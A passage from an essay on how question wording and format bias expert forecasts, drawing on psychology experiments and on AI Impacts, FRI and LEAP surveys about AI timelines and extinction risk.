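For the Chicago students, this gives (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.50 − 0.14), or about 0.42. The table applies the same formula to median answers from other experiments. The stock-index and decision-analyst results come from Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), a chapter in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), which repeated the 2003 study, provides the online result.

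| Respondents | Event | Share of the options | Median answers | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | Jakarta stock index ends the year at 4,000 or below | 1 in 4 or 3 in 4 | 25% or 75% | 1.00 |
| MBA students | NASDAQ index ends the year at 4,000 or below | 1 in 4 or 3 in 4 | 25% or 50% | 0.50 |
| Chicago undergraduates | Sunday is the hottest day | 1 in 7 or 1 in 2 | 15% or 30% | 0.42 |
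| Americans online | The same weather question | 1 in 7 or 1 in 2 | 15% or 24% | 0.25 |
| Decision analysts | Their society has over 1,000 members in five years | 1 in 5 or 4 in 5 | 12% or 27% | 0.25 |

These weights are rough, because they assume that both groups had the same beliefs and were equally influenced by the number of ranges, but they show how much knowledge matters. The MBA students gave their own knowledge of the Jakarta index a median rating of 0 out of 10, and their median answers simply followed the number of ranges. For the NASDAQ, where they rated their knowledge at 7, the number of ranges had about half as much influence.

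The decision analysts are the most worrying group because they study or practise turning expert judgement into probabilities, and the question was about their own society. One group saw five membership ranges, with only the top one above 1,000, while the other saw five ranges with four above 1,000. The second group gave more than twice the probability to the society having over 1,000 members. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, conclude that even top experts in the field are open to the bias, though it weakens as people learn more about the subject.

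Fox and Clemen also think the fault-tree result arises partly because people start by giving each branch the same probability and then adjust too little, so removing branches raises the probabilities of the rest. One of their experiments supports this explanation over the idea that people just overlook possibilities they aren't reminded of. They asked how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and other rivals within that single option didn't raise its probability, but asking for a separate probability for each rival raised the total significantly.

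An independent test reproduced the effect, but in a weaker form. Ding and Feldman gave 603 Americans four of the original tasks and found support for the effect in three. Of the eleven effects they compared, seven were smaller than in 2003, one was about as large and three did not appear. On one question, participants read a recommendation letter and estimated the probability that the candidate would get a job. The median estimate was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten candidates.

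The task that failed to replicate is the one most like a vote, because people chose between two payments and never stated a probability. One payment was certain, and the other was larger but depended on an uncertain event. In the original study, 23% took the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the shares were 21% and 24%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

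There is also a mathematical reason why partition dependence is mainly a problem for people who ask for numbers rather than votes. In the blend, an expert who gives two scenarios 20% and 80% reports 32% and 68%. The gap shrinks, but the likelier scenario stays ahead as long as the even split has a weight below 1. The pull toward an even split therefore can't by itself make an expert vote for the scenario she thinks less likely.

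The distortion could be large for rare outcomes. In the AI Impacts question about five outcomes of advanced AI, an even split would give each outcome 20%. Someone who believed the worst outcome had a 1% chance, but gave the even split the decision analysts' weight of 0.25, would report 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%. The answers alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened. Researchers could estimate the weight and correct for it by running a survey that gave some respondents three outcomes and others seven.

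*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a correction of this kind for experts who answer online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. Its model includes both the bias toward an even split among the options and the influence of a person's earlier answers on later ones. A team that gives the same experts a series of scenarios should therefore vary the order as well as the options.

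### A detailed story and one of its parts

A bundled scenario can't be more probable than any of the claims in it. If driverless taxis have a 60% chance of taking over, and streets have a 70% chance of becoming safer if they do, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Adding more claims can't raise that figure, but the extra detail often makes the story more believable, and people who judge its probability by how believable it is will rate it too high. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

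Tversky and Kahneman tested it on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

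A second pair of questions produced a smaller difference. Respondents gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall along with a dramatic rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so mentioning them raises the estimate less.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. Those who read about Poland may not have reasoned badly, either. They may have seen the invasion as a serious danger that the other group had overlooked. In that case the other group made the mistake, more by failing to think of an invasion than by reasoning badly. Either way, the practical result for a survey team is that experts gave the detailed story a higher probability than other experts gave one of its parts.

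Estimating such small probabilities on a scale with nine fixed levels is also very different from choosing between two likely futures. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests is closer to a vote, because people ranked statements about a murder suspect, Mr P., by likelihood instead of estimating probabilities. When one statement said he "killed one of his employees", 23% ranked it above the statement that he was a drug addict. When the murder claim added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it above the drug addiction, although the added motive excludes killings for any other reason.

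Both scenarios in a pair are usually stories, so the fallacy could help either. The one with the more convincing chain of causes probably benefits, even if it contains more claims and so has more ways to be wrong. In the 2011 pair on young people, for example, the negative text contained more claims than the positive one, but the extra claims may also have made it more vivid.

Tversky and Kahneman noticed a related bias, in which people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed. For driverless taxis to take over, the vehicles must become cheap, cities must permit them and passengers must trust them. Each step may look likely, which makes the whole takeover look likely, while none of the dozens of ways it can fail is a convincing story by itself. But if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 51%.

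Asking about each claim separately helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because everyone in it also belongs to the first. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it fell to 11%. The survey team could likewise ask about the takeover and the safer streets separately before asking about both.

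### Reading a scenario beside its opposite

Pairing a scenario with its opposite may change how people picture it. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, one on product demand and one on a stock market index. People forecast what would happen if a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some saw only that scenario, while others also saw its opposite.

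People who saw both a best-case and a worst-case scenario made more extreme forecasts than people who saw only one, and were more confident in them. They expected higher demand in the best case and lower demand in the worst case. Seeing the second scenario should not have changed their forecasts for the first, because it describes a different possible world.

These experiments show how people fill in the details of a scenario, not which scenario they think more likely, but the details they imagine can affect that judgement. An expert who reads that driverless taxis will make streets safer may imagine a modest improvement. If the scenario beside it describes streets that are no safer, she may imagine a dramatic improvement instead, and reject the first scenario because she doubts so large a change. Another expert might find the contrast attractive and vote for the safer streets. The experiments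 don't show which reaction is more common, so this effect could move a vote share either way.

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports a companion experiment on whether pairs of scenarios make ordinary forecasts more accurate. In it, 68 business students in Turkey forecast demand for six phones and tablets. All saw a graph of sales over the previous 20 weeks. About a third saw nothing else, and the rest also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in mild or strong language.

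The sales figures were artificial. They varied randomly around 125 units a week, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. The table gives the average distance from it:

| Forecaster | Average error in units |
|---|---|
| Students with graphs only | 16.88 |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.27 |
| Students with strong scenarios | 23.37 |
| Commercial forecasting software | 10.67 |

People who extend a graph give too much weight to the last point, even when it is only noise, and the scenarios seem to have made this mistake worse. In the steadier series, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units for every unit by which the last week's sales exceeded the average. Students with scenarios raised them by about 1.5. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal think students favoured the scenario that agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other. If experts do this too,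 their votes on a pair of scenarios about driverless taxis could shift more than the news justifies in the month after a successful launch or a crash.

The scenarios didn't make students more cautious either. Nearly all students in every group greatly underestimated how much sales could vary. Those who had scenarios still rated them as useful, with averages above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The experiment was somewhat biased against scenarios. Its figures were random, so no scenario could contain information that would improve a forecast, whereas a real one might alert a manager to a supplier in trouble. The experiment does show that a balanced pair of scenarios can do harm when it adds no information. The students didn't weigh the two texts equally, so balancing them did not prevent the harm.

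### Hopes reported as expectations

Hope can lead an expert to choose the hopeful option, (a), in Pew and Elon's surveys in two ways. She may expect (b) but knowingly tick (a) to show support, in which case the survey records her view wrongly but doesn't change it. Or her hope may make (a) seem more likely to her, so that she sincerely reports an expectation that is too optimistic. Written comments mainly reveal the first effect, because people seldom notice the second in themselves.

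The evidence for the second kind is mixed. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal cite experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues in which people predicting how long their own tasks would take concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. But people control much of their own tasks, and they may have been describing a plan rather than a forecast. In the experiment on phones and tablets, students who read both scenarios were no more optimistic overall than those who read neither. The students had nothing to gain from higher sales, however, whereas many technology experts have careers or investments that depend on the outcome.

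A survey can separate experts' hopes from their expectations by asking both which future they would prefer and which they expect. An expert who has already stated her hope has less reason to express it through her forecast. The answers would also show how closely hopes and expectations match across the panel. A close match would be a reason to treat the vote with caution, though it wouldn't prove wishful thinking, since engineers often choose to work on a technology because they expect it to do good.

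Numerical questions don't remove the temptation, since an expert can inflate a probability as easily as she can tick a box, but they let her give in to it only partly. Someone who expects (b) but hopes for (a) might raise her stated probability of (a) from 35% to 45%, which shifts a panel's average a little. If she had to choose one or the other, giving in would move her whole vote from (b) to (a).

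### Experts and scenario exercises

The effects differ in how well researchers have established them among experts:

| Effect | Evidence from experts | Evidence from students or the public |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of outcomes left off a list | Car mechanics | People without special training |
| More middle answers when the survey offers one | No randomised test cited here | The American public |
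| Pull of an even split | Decision analysts | MBA students, undergraduates, Americans online |
| Higher probability for a detailed story than for its part | Professional forecasters | Undergraduates |
| Less accurate forecasts after reading opposite scenarios | No randomised test cited here | Business students |
| Hopes reported as expectations | Comments from Pew and Elon's panels | People predicting their own tasks |

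The hopeful votes are the only evidence from scenario pairs about the future of technology, and that evidence consists of comments, not an experiment. The students' scenarios about phones and tablets come closest to an experimental test, but they described a product's sales over the next week, a much narrower question than how the internet will affect a generation.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes tests in which political experts worked through detailed scenarios of how countries such as Canada and Japan might change or stay the same. The experts found many of the scenarios plausible and raised the probability they gave to each, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%.

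Scenario questions distorted the forecasts of open-minded experts most. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many different ideas foxes, and those who apply one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes are usually the better forecasters and respond more to evidence. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs only 19%. But foxes' openness also made them more willing to believe each new story. Hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theory, which helped keep their probabilities consistent.

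Knowledge may even make people overestimate rare events more. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports in its summary of the book that experts overestimated the chance of such events by more than well-informed non-specialists did. This seems to conflict with the finding that knowledge weakens the tendency to divide probability evenly among the options. Perhaps knowledge helps an expert tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but also helps her imagine in detail how an unlikely one could happen.

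Someone who gives three exclusive futures 60%, 50% and 40% can divide each by 1.5 to get 40%, 33% and 27%, which add up to 100%. But if a vivid story raised one future's probability more than the others', that future is still rated too high relative to them. A vote hides the problem, because an expert who finds both scenarios highly plausible can choose one without noticing that her credences exceed 100%. However, Tetlock's experts worked through many stories in depth, and reading two paragraphs may have a much smaller effect.

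Considering alternatives can help if people do it with some discipline. The Good Judgment Project trained some of its forecasters to come up with new futures, take more possibilities seriously and use decision trees. It also warned them not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and not to predict too much change. A separate course taught them to check how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

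Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. The training covered several techniques, so these gains don't measure the effect of considering alternatives alone. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal note that research on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence has had mixed results, but some experiments found a benefit when people wrote their own scenarios instead of reading someone else's. A survey team could draw on both by asking experts to list the possible futures themselves, then give them probabilities that add up to 100%.

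## Whether numerical questions escape wording effects

Experts who list the possible futures themselves aren't limited to a survey team's options, but someone still has to word the question. AI Impacts has measured the effect of wording by giving random groups of AI researchers different versions of the same question. Some versions produced forecasts that differed by more than 13 years, which is how far its main forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

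### A year or a probability

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to name years for fixed probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers as they stood before any curve-fitting. For high-level machine intelligence, they were:

| Years from the survey | Chance, from researchers who named years | Chance, from researchers who named probabilities |
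|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | – | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | – |

Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so the two groups' answers should lie on roughly one curve. But in the curves Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers, the group that named years reached a 50% chance in 17 years (about 2040), while the other group took 34 (about 2057). The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two formats with equal weight.

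Wording also affects forecasts of narrower milestones. Researchers asked for the probability that retail sales work would be fully automated by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

AI Impacts first noticed the pattern in 2016, among both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence "modest" and says nobody knows which format gives more reliable answers.

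Nobody has explained why the researchers who stated probabilities gave lower figures than the other group's dates imply. The pull of an even split doesn't seem to be the cause, because it would move stated probabilities towards 50% and so raise low figures.

A survey on a different topic found no such gap in the middle of the range. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. They also randomised the format, and these were the median answers:

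| Question | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

After Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves, median forecasts did not differ significantly between respondents who named years and those who named probabilities. The two formats agreed less well for later dates. Members of the public who named years reached a 90% probability by 2075, while those who named probabilities reached only 60% by 2100.

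Part of the reason may be that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues think this may have made those people's forecasts too early. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that an event will never happen cannot truthfully name a year by which its probability will reach 90%. When the question gives fixed years instead, they can answer 75% for even the most distant year.

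Some evidence favours questions that fix the probabilities and ask for values, though it doesn't come from questions about AI dates. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's value in roubles. In one format, people divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 when they named values, but at only 0.26 when they gave probabilities.

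Naming values was the better way to find people who are consistently good at forecasting, but that doesn't mean it made their forecasts more accurate. Zhu and colleagues also had to score the two formats by different rules, which may account for some of the difference. Some people were confused by the task of naming values and, for instance, gave a lower value for the 75% point than for the 25% point.

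### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people asked for a probability use 50% as a figure of speech. Surveys that ask for a percentage often get a surprising number of 50s. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin concluded in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many of these respondents had the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and meant that they had no idea. The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, later added a follow-up question for people who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to a certain age. It asked whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or whether they were just unsure, and many said they were unsure.

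Answers of "50%" that mean "I don't know" can distort an average badly when the event is improbable. Suppose 80 experts give an outcome an average chance of 10% and another 20 write "50%" because they don't know. The panel's mean rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The median would move less, which is one reason to prefer it. If John Markoff had given 50% for AI and jobs because the outcome was too hard to predict, readers could not have told him apart from an expert who judged the evidence evenly balanced.

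Averages near 50% are ambiguous for the same reason. Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and researchers how likely it is that people could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience. They interpret the mean answers, 57% for the public and 55% for researchers, as a sign that both groups were unsure. But individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which means many were far from 50%.

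Fixed-probabilities questions supply the percentages, so experts can't answer 50% to mean "I don't know", although an expert with no idea still has to invent a year. Fixed-years questions do allow such answers. The median chance given for high-level machine intelligence within 40 years was exactly 50%, but that could happen even if no one used 50% this way. Stronger evidence would be many answers at 50% and few at 45% or 55%, which anyone can check in the data Adamczewski has published.

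### Every task or every occupation

The widest gap in the AI Impacts surveys is between forecasts for two descriptions of machines that can do all human work. High-level machine intelligence requires machines that beat human workers on quality and cost at every task, and "full automation of labor" requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

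Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and others when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation). The 1,714 who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022. These answers are inconsistent because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

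If the two descriptions refer to the same event, the 69 years are a wording effect of enormous size. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, but they give several reasons why wording may not account for all of it:

- Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who expects a war or a collapse in research would give a later date for occupations.
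- Before they answered about all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to go.
- "Tasks" may suggest mental work, while "occupations" more obviously include work with the hands.
- Some researchers may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

Naming a holdout could greatly affect researchers' forecasts. "Every task" covers a very long list of claims, and people tend to overrate the chance that a long list of steps will all succeed. A researcher who has just imagined machines replacing a surgeon has a specific obstacle in mind. If that explains the gap, the later date may come from more careful thought. But the exercise may also have focused researchers on the hardest cases and made them too pessimistic.

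The survey question about full automation of labor is easy to misread as asking about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes full automation of labor as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, whereas the survey question excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of the report, though human researchers checked it, so it is only weak evidence of how AI researchers read the question.

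A repeat of the survey could separate these explanations by removing the differences one at a time, for example by asking some researchers about all occupations without first asking about particular jobs. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it described those results as "coming soon", and by May 2026 it had posted nothing newer on its blog. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large survey.

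### One forecast from both questions

Adamczewski thinks publishing the two dates side by side lets readers pick the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six reported only the date for tasks, and one reported both.

He dealt with this by treating the questions as two versions of one and pooling the answers. Fewer researchers answered the question about occupations, so he resampled their answers until both questions had equal weight. He also used curves that pass through all three points each researcher gave, whereas those of Grace and colleagues sometimes miss one badly. For each year, he took the median of the researchers' probabilities, while Grace and colleagues had taken the mean.

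| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations is from Adamczewski's table. The published figure is 2116.)

In the last column, the pooled forecast reaches 80% before either of the forecasts that went into it. The switch from mean to median causes this, since pooling alone couldn't. In the early years, most researchers give a probability near zero and a few give a high one, which pulls the mean above the median. In the later years, most are nearly certain and a doubtful minority pulls the mean below the median. The median therefore starts lower and ends higher, which makes the panel look surer than the mean does. The new curves made hardly any difference to the totals, but switching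 to the median moved dates by decades. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

He is moderately confident about combining the questions. One objection is that if tasks and occupations are different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. He answers that researchers often combine things that are only partly alike, and that anyone who rejects this should also want separate forecasts for fixed years and fixed probabilities, which Grace and colleagues merge. That comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because fixed years and fixed probabilities clearly concern the same event. Averaging also doesn't correct a bias. If only one wording yields sound answers, an equal mixture gives half its weight to unsound ones.

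Adamczewski's advice on presentation is easier to accept. He recommends reporting two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range of opinion. The middle half of the individual forecasts for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. He notes that this spread reflects wording as well as disagreement, so a purist might say that expert opinion on the question is "undefined or unstable".

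The forecasts are more useful for tracking change. AI Impacts asks almost the same questions in the same mixture each time, so a constant bias would largely cancel out between surveys. In 2023, even the time format with the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Researchers had therefore come to expect earlier dates, whichever format comes closer to their beliefs.

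### Five per cent or one in 15 million

FRI, which runs the LEAP panel, found a much larger effect with improbable events. In a 2022 tournament, it asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median expert put it at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, said FRI had also put the questions to several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

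FRI then asked these people again, showing them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000. People answered in the form "1 in X", and the median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The original 5% is 750,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million.

Unlike AI Impacts' comparisons, this one was not randomised. The same people answered both times, and they may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high. FRI also changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could explain the lower answers. When it later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very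 low. In either case, 1 in 15 million is no more reliable a measure of what they believed than 5% was.

Readers argued about the cause in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). One critic blamed the switch to odds, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in things like election forecasts. Someone replied that the examples probably mattered more. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The critic replied that an effect smaller than nearly a millionfold could still be very large. By the time of Karger's interview, FRI had not tried the new prompt on either group.

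FRI regards this as a general difficulty with small probabilities. Avital Morris, writing with FRI in September 2023, said that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overrate its chance once someone asks them to think about it. FRI planned to test whether good forecasters can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as lightning. Karger suggests practising on events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings, to learn which prompts produce accurate answers.

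He also recalls a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. A listener who heard only the number would have thought she was alarmed.

Katja Grace doubts that the problem undermines her own survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she points out that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are better. She would also expect people who think about AI risk longer to encounter other rare events and lower their estimates, but in her survey, those who had thought about it a lot gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.

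Her survey also shows that changing the wording can matter very little. Random groups of researchers each answered one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. One version had no time limit, one had a limit of 100 years, and one covered only cases in which people fail to control the AI. The medians were all 5% or 10%. All three versions asked for a percentage without listing rare events, so they don't test the change that made the difference in FRI's survey.

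### Why votes can look steadier

Pew and Elon gave the whole panel one version of each scenario pair, so there are no comparable figures for the effect of their wording. Nobody knows how far the 55% vote for the positive scenario about young people would have moved if the negative one had been shorter. AI Impacts found its 17-year and 69-year gaps only because it looked for them. The published record therefore can't show whether numerical questions are more or less sensitive to wording than votes.

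The dates that researchers give offer some idea of how they would have voted on an either-or question. Suppose AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023 to choose between a 2060 in which machines can do every task and a 2060 in which they can't. Most of those who named years put the 50% date well before then, so they would presumably have voted that machines can. If the question had said "every occupation" instead of "every task", most would have voted that machines can't, because the median date for that was 70 years away.

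The change of prompt would hardly have affected a vote on human extinction by 2100. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 1 in 15 million would both choose "humanity survives". The result would be stable because the vote doesn't record differences between probabilities below 50%, including the difference between a risk that governments should spend heavily to reduce and one they can disregard.

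A fair test would ask random groups about the same events, either as votes or as probabilities, with two wordings of each, and count how often the wording would change a decision. Wording would affect decisions at different probabilities in the two formats. Suppose a city council should retrain its taxi drivers if the chance of a driverless takeover is above 25%. A wording that lowers every expert's estimate from 55% to 45% would reverse a unanimous vote, but the estimates would still favor retraining. A drop from 30% to 20% would change what the council should do, even though every expert would vote no under both wordings.

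## A three-scenario question about AI in 2030

Researchers can confuse votes with probabilities even when a survey collects numbers. In LEAP's first round, in mid-2025, FRI described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists to predict how a later panel would vote on them. FRI then reported the predicted votes as the scenarios' probabilities.

### Predicting a verdict

Each description runs to several paragraphs. These are some of the main claims:

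| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but people still make almost all breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | AI does years of research in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an expert eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
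| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Need only normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Home robots | Make coffee and handle a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any American home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
| Driverless cars | Still can't go everywhere a human driver can | Can go everywhere a human driver can | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |

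Murphy and colleagues told panellists to consider what AI could do, not how widely people used it. A capability counted only if a system could do the task for no more than a professional's pay and, in most cases, at least as reliably as the professional.

Panellists had to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. On average, experts predicted 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Superforecasters predicted 14% for rapid progress, and the public predicted 26%.

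FRI asked about votes because no official statistic will show whether progress was "moderate". It plans to ask the LEAP panel, or one with a similar make-up, in December 2030 which scenario fits best, and to score the predictions against the result. Connacher Murphy, the report's first-named author, calls this "intersubjective resolution" and says it lets FRI reward accuracy on a question that would otherwise have no agreed answer.

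But this design also rewards panellists for predicting the later panel's mistakes. An expert who expects hype to sway the 2030 panel should predict more votes for rapid progress, even if she doesn't expect rapid progress herself. LEAP asked only for a prediction of the votes, whereas the surprisingly popular method also asks people for their own answer.

### What "best match" covers

The first published criticism came within days of the report's release in November 2025. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that FRI dropped the words "best matching" when presenting the results. FRI's announcement gave rapid progress a "23% chance" and described it as a world where AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

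A scenario can be the best match without coming true. Suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms every programmer and speeds up research enormously, but robots are still clumsy. The rapid scenario would be partly false, but many panellists might still choose it as the closest of the three. One LEAP forecaster expected roughly this mixture, with rapid progress in most areas and moderate progress in robotics. The slow scenario would likewise be the best match for a world in which AI had not improved since 2025.

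The chance that a bundled scenario is the closest of three can therefore be much higher than the chance that all its claims are true. Murphy accepted this criticism and said he would add the missing qualifier to the report.

### A predicted share and a probability

Bouchard also pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress, she should answer 30% whether she is fairly sure or almost certain of that figure. Likewise, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning.

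*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the blogger titotal, distinguishes three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that will choose it. LEAP asked for the share, but its report described the responses as the chance of a "rapid" verdict in a footnote and as the chance of rapid progress in the main text.

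Suppose an expert has a credence of 23% in rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid". If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance of that verdict. Her probability of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36%. According to titotal, the verdict's probability equals her credence only if she thinks the panel can't be wrong. The two possible errors could also cancel out, for instance if the 20% were 3%, but there is no reason to expect that.

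For the predicted share, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people. The expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. FRI scores the predictions by squared error, according to titotal, so her best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

(0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 = 21.28 / 57 ≈ 37%

The post gives 20 people, or 35%, which comes from using 11 instead of 13 in the calculation, but the slip doesn't affect the argument. If FRI scored by the size of the error rather than its square, her best answer would be the more likely outcome, 13 people or 23%. The same beliefs can produce answers 14 points apart, depending on a scoring rule that few panellists are likely to have had in mind.

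Running the calculation backwards shows how little the reported 23% reveals. Let r be an expert's predicted share for "rapid", a the share she expects if progress is rapid, and b the share she expects if it isn't. Under squared-error scoring, her credence in rapid progress is

c = (r − b) / (a − b)

Here are the credences behind an answer of 23% for four imaginary panels:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied credence in rapid progress |
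|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

FRI's original reading is correct in the first row, where everyone on the later panel recognises what has happened. Bouchard compares the LEAP question to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. She argues that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, because nearly all volcanologists will agree once it has happened. But under squared-error scoring the best answer is 51%, so a predicted share can measure credence when the outcome is unmistakable. The LEAP scenarios leave much more room for disagreement.

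### What panellists thought they were answering

All of this assumes that panellists answered the question as FRI asked it. The question and its scenarios took up about three and a half pages, with the task stated at the top. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had read the percentages as the chances that each scenario would get the most votes. He thought his mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

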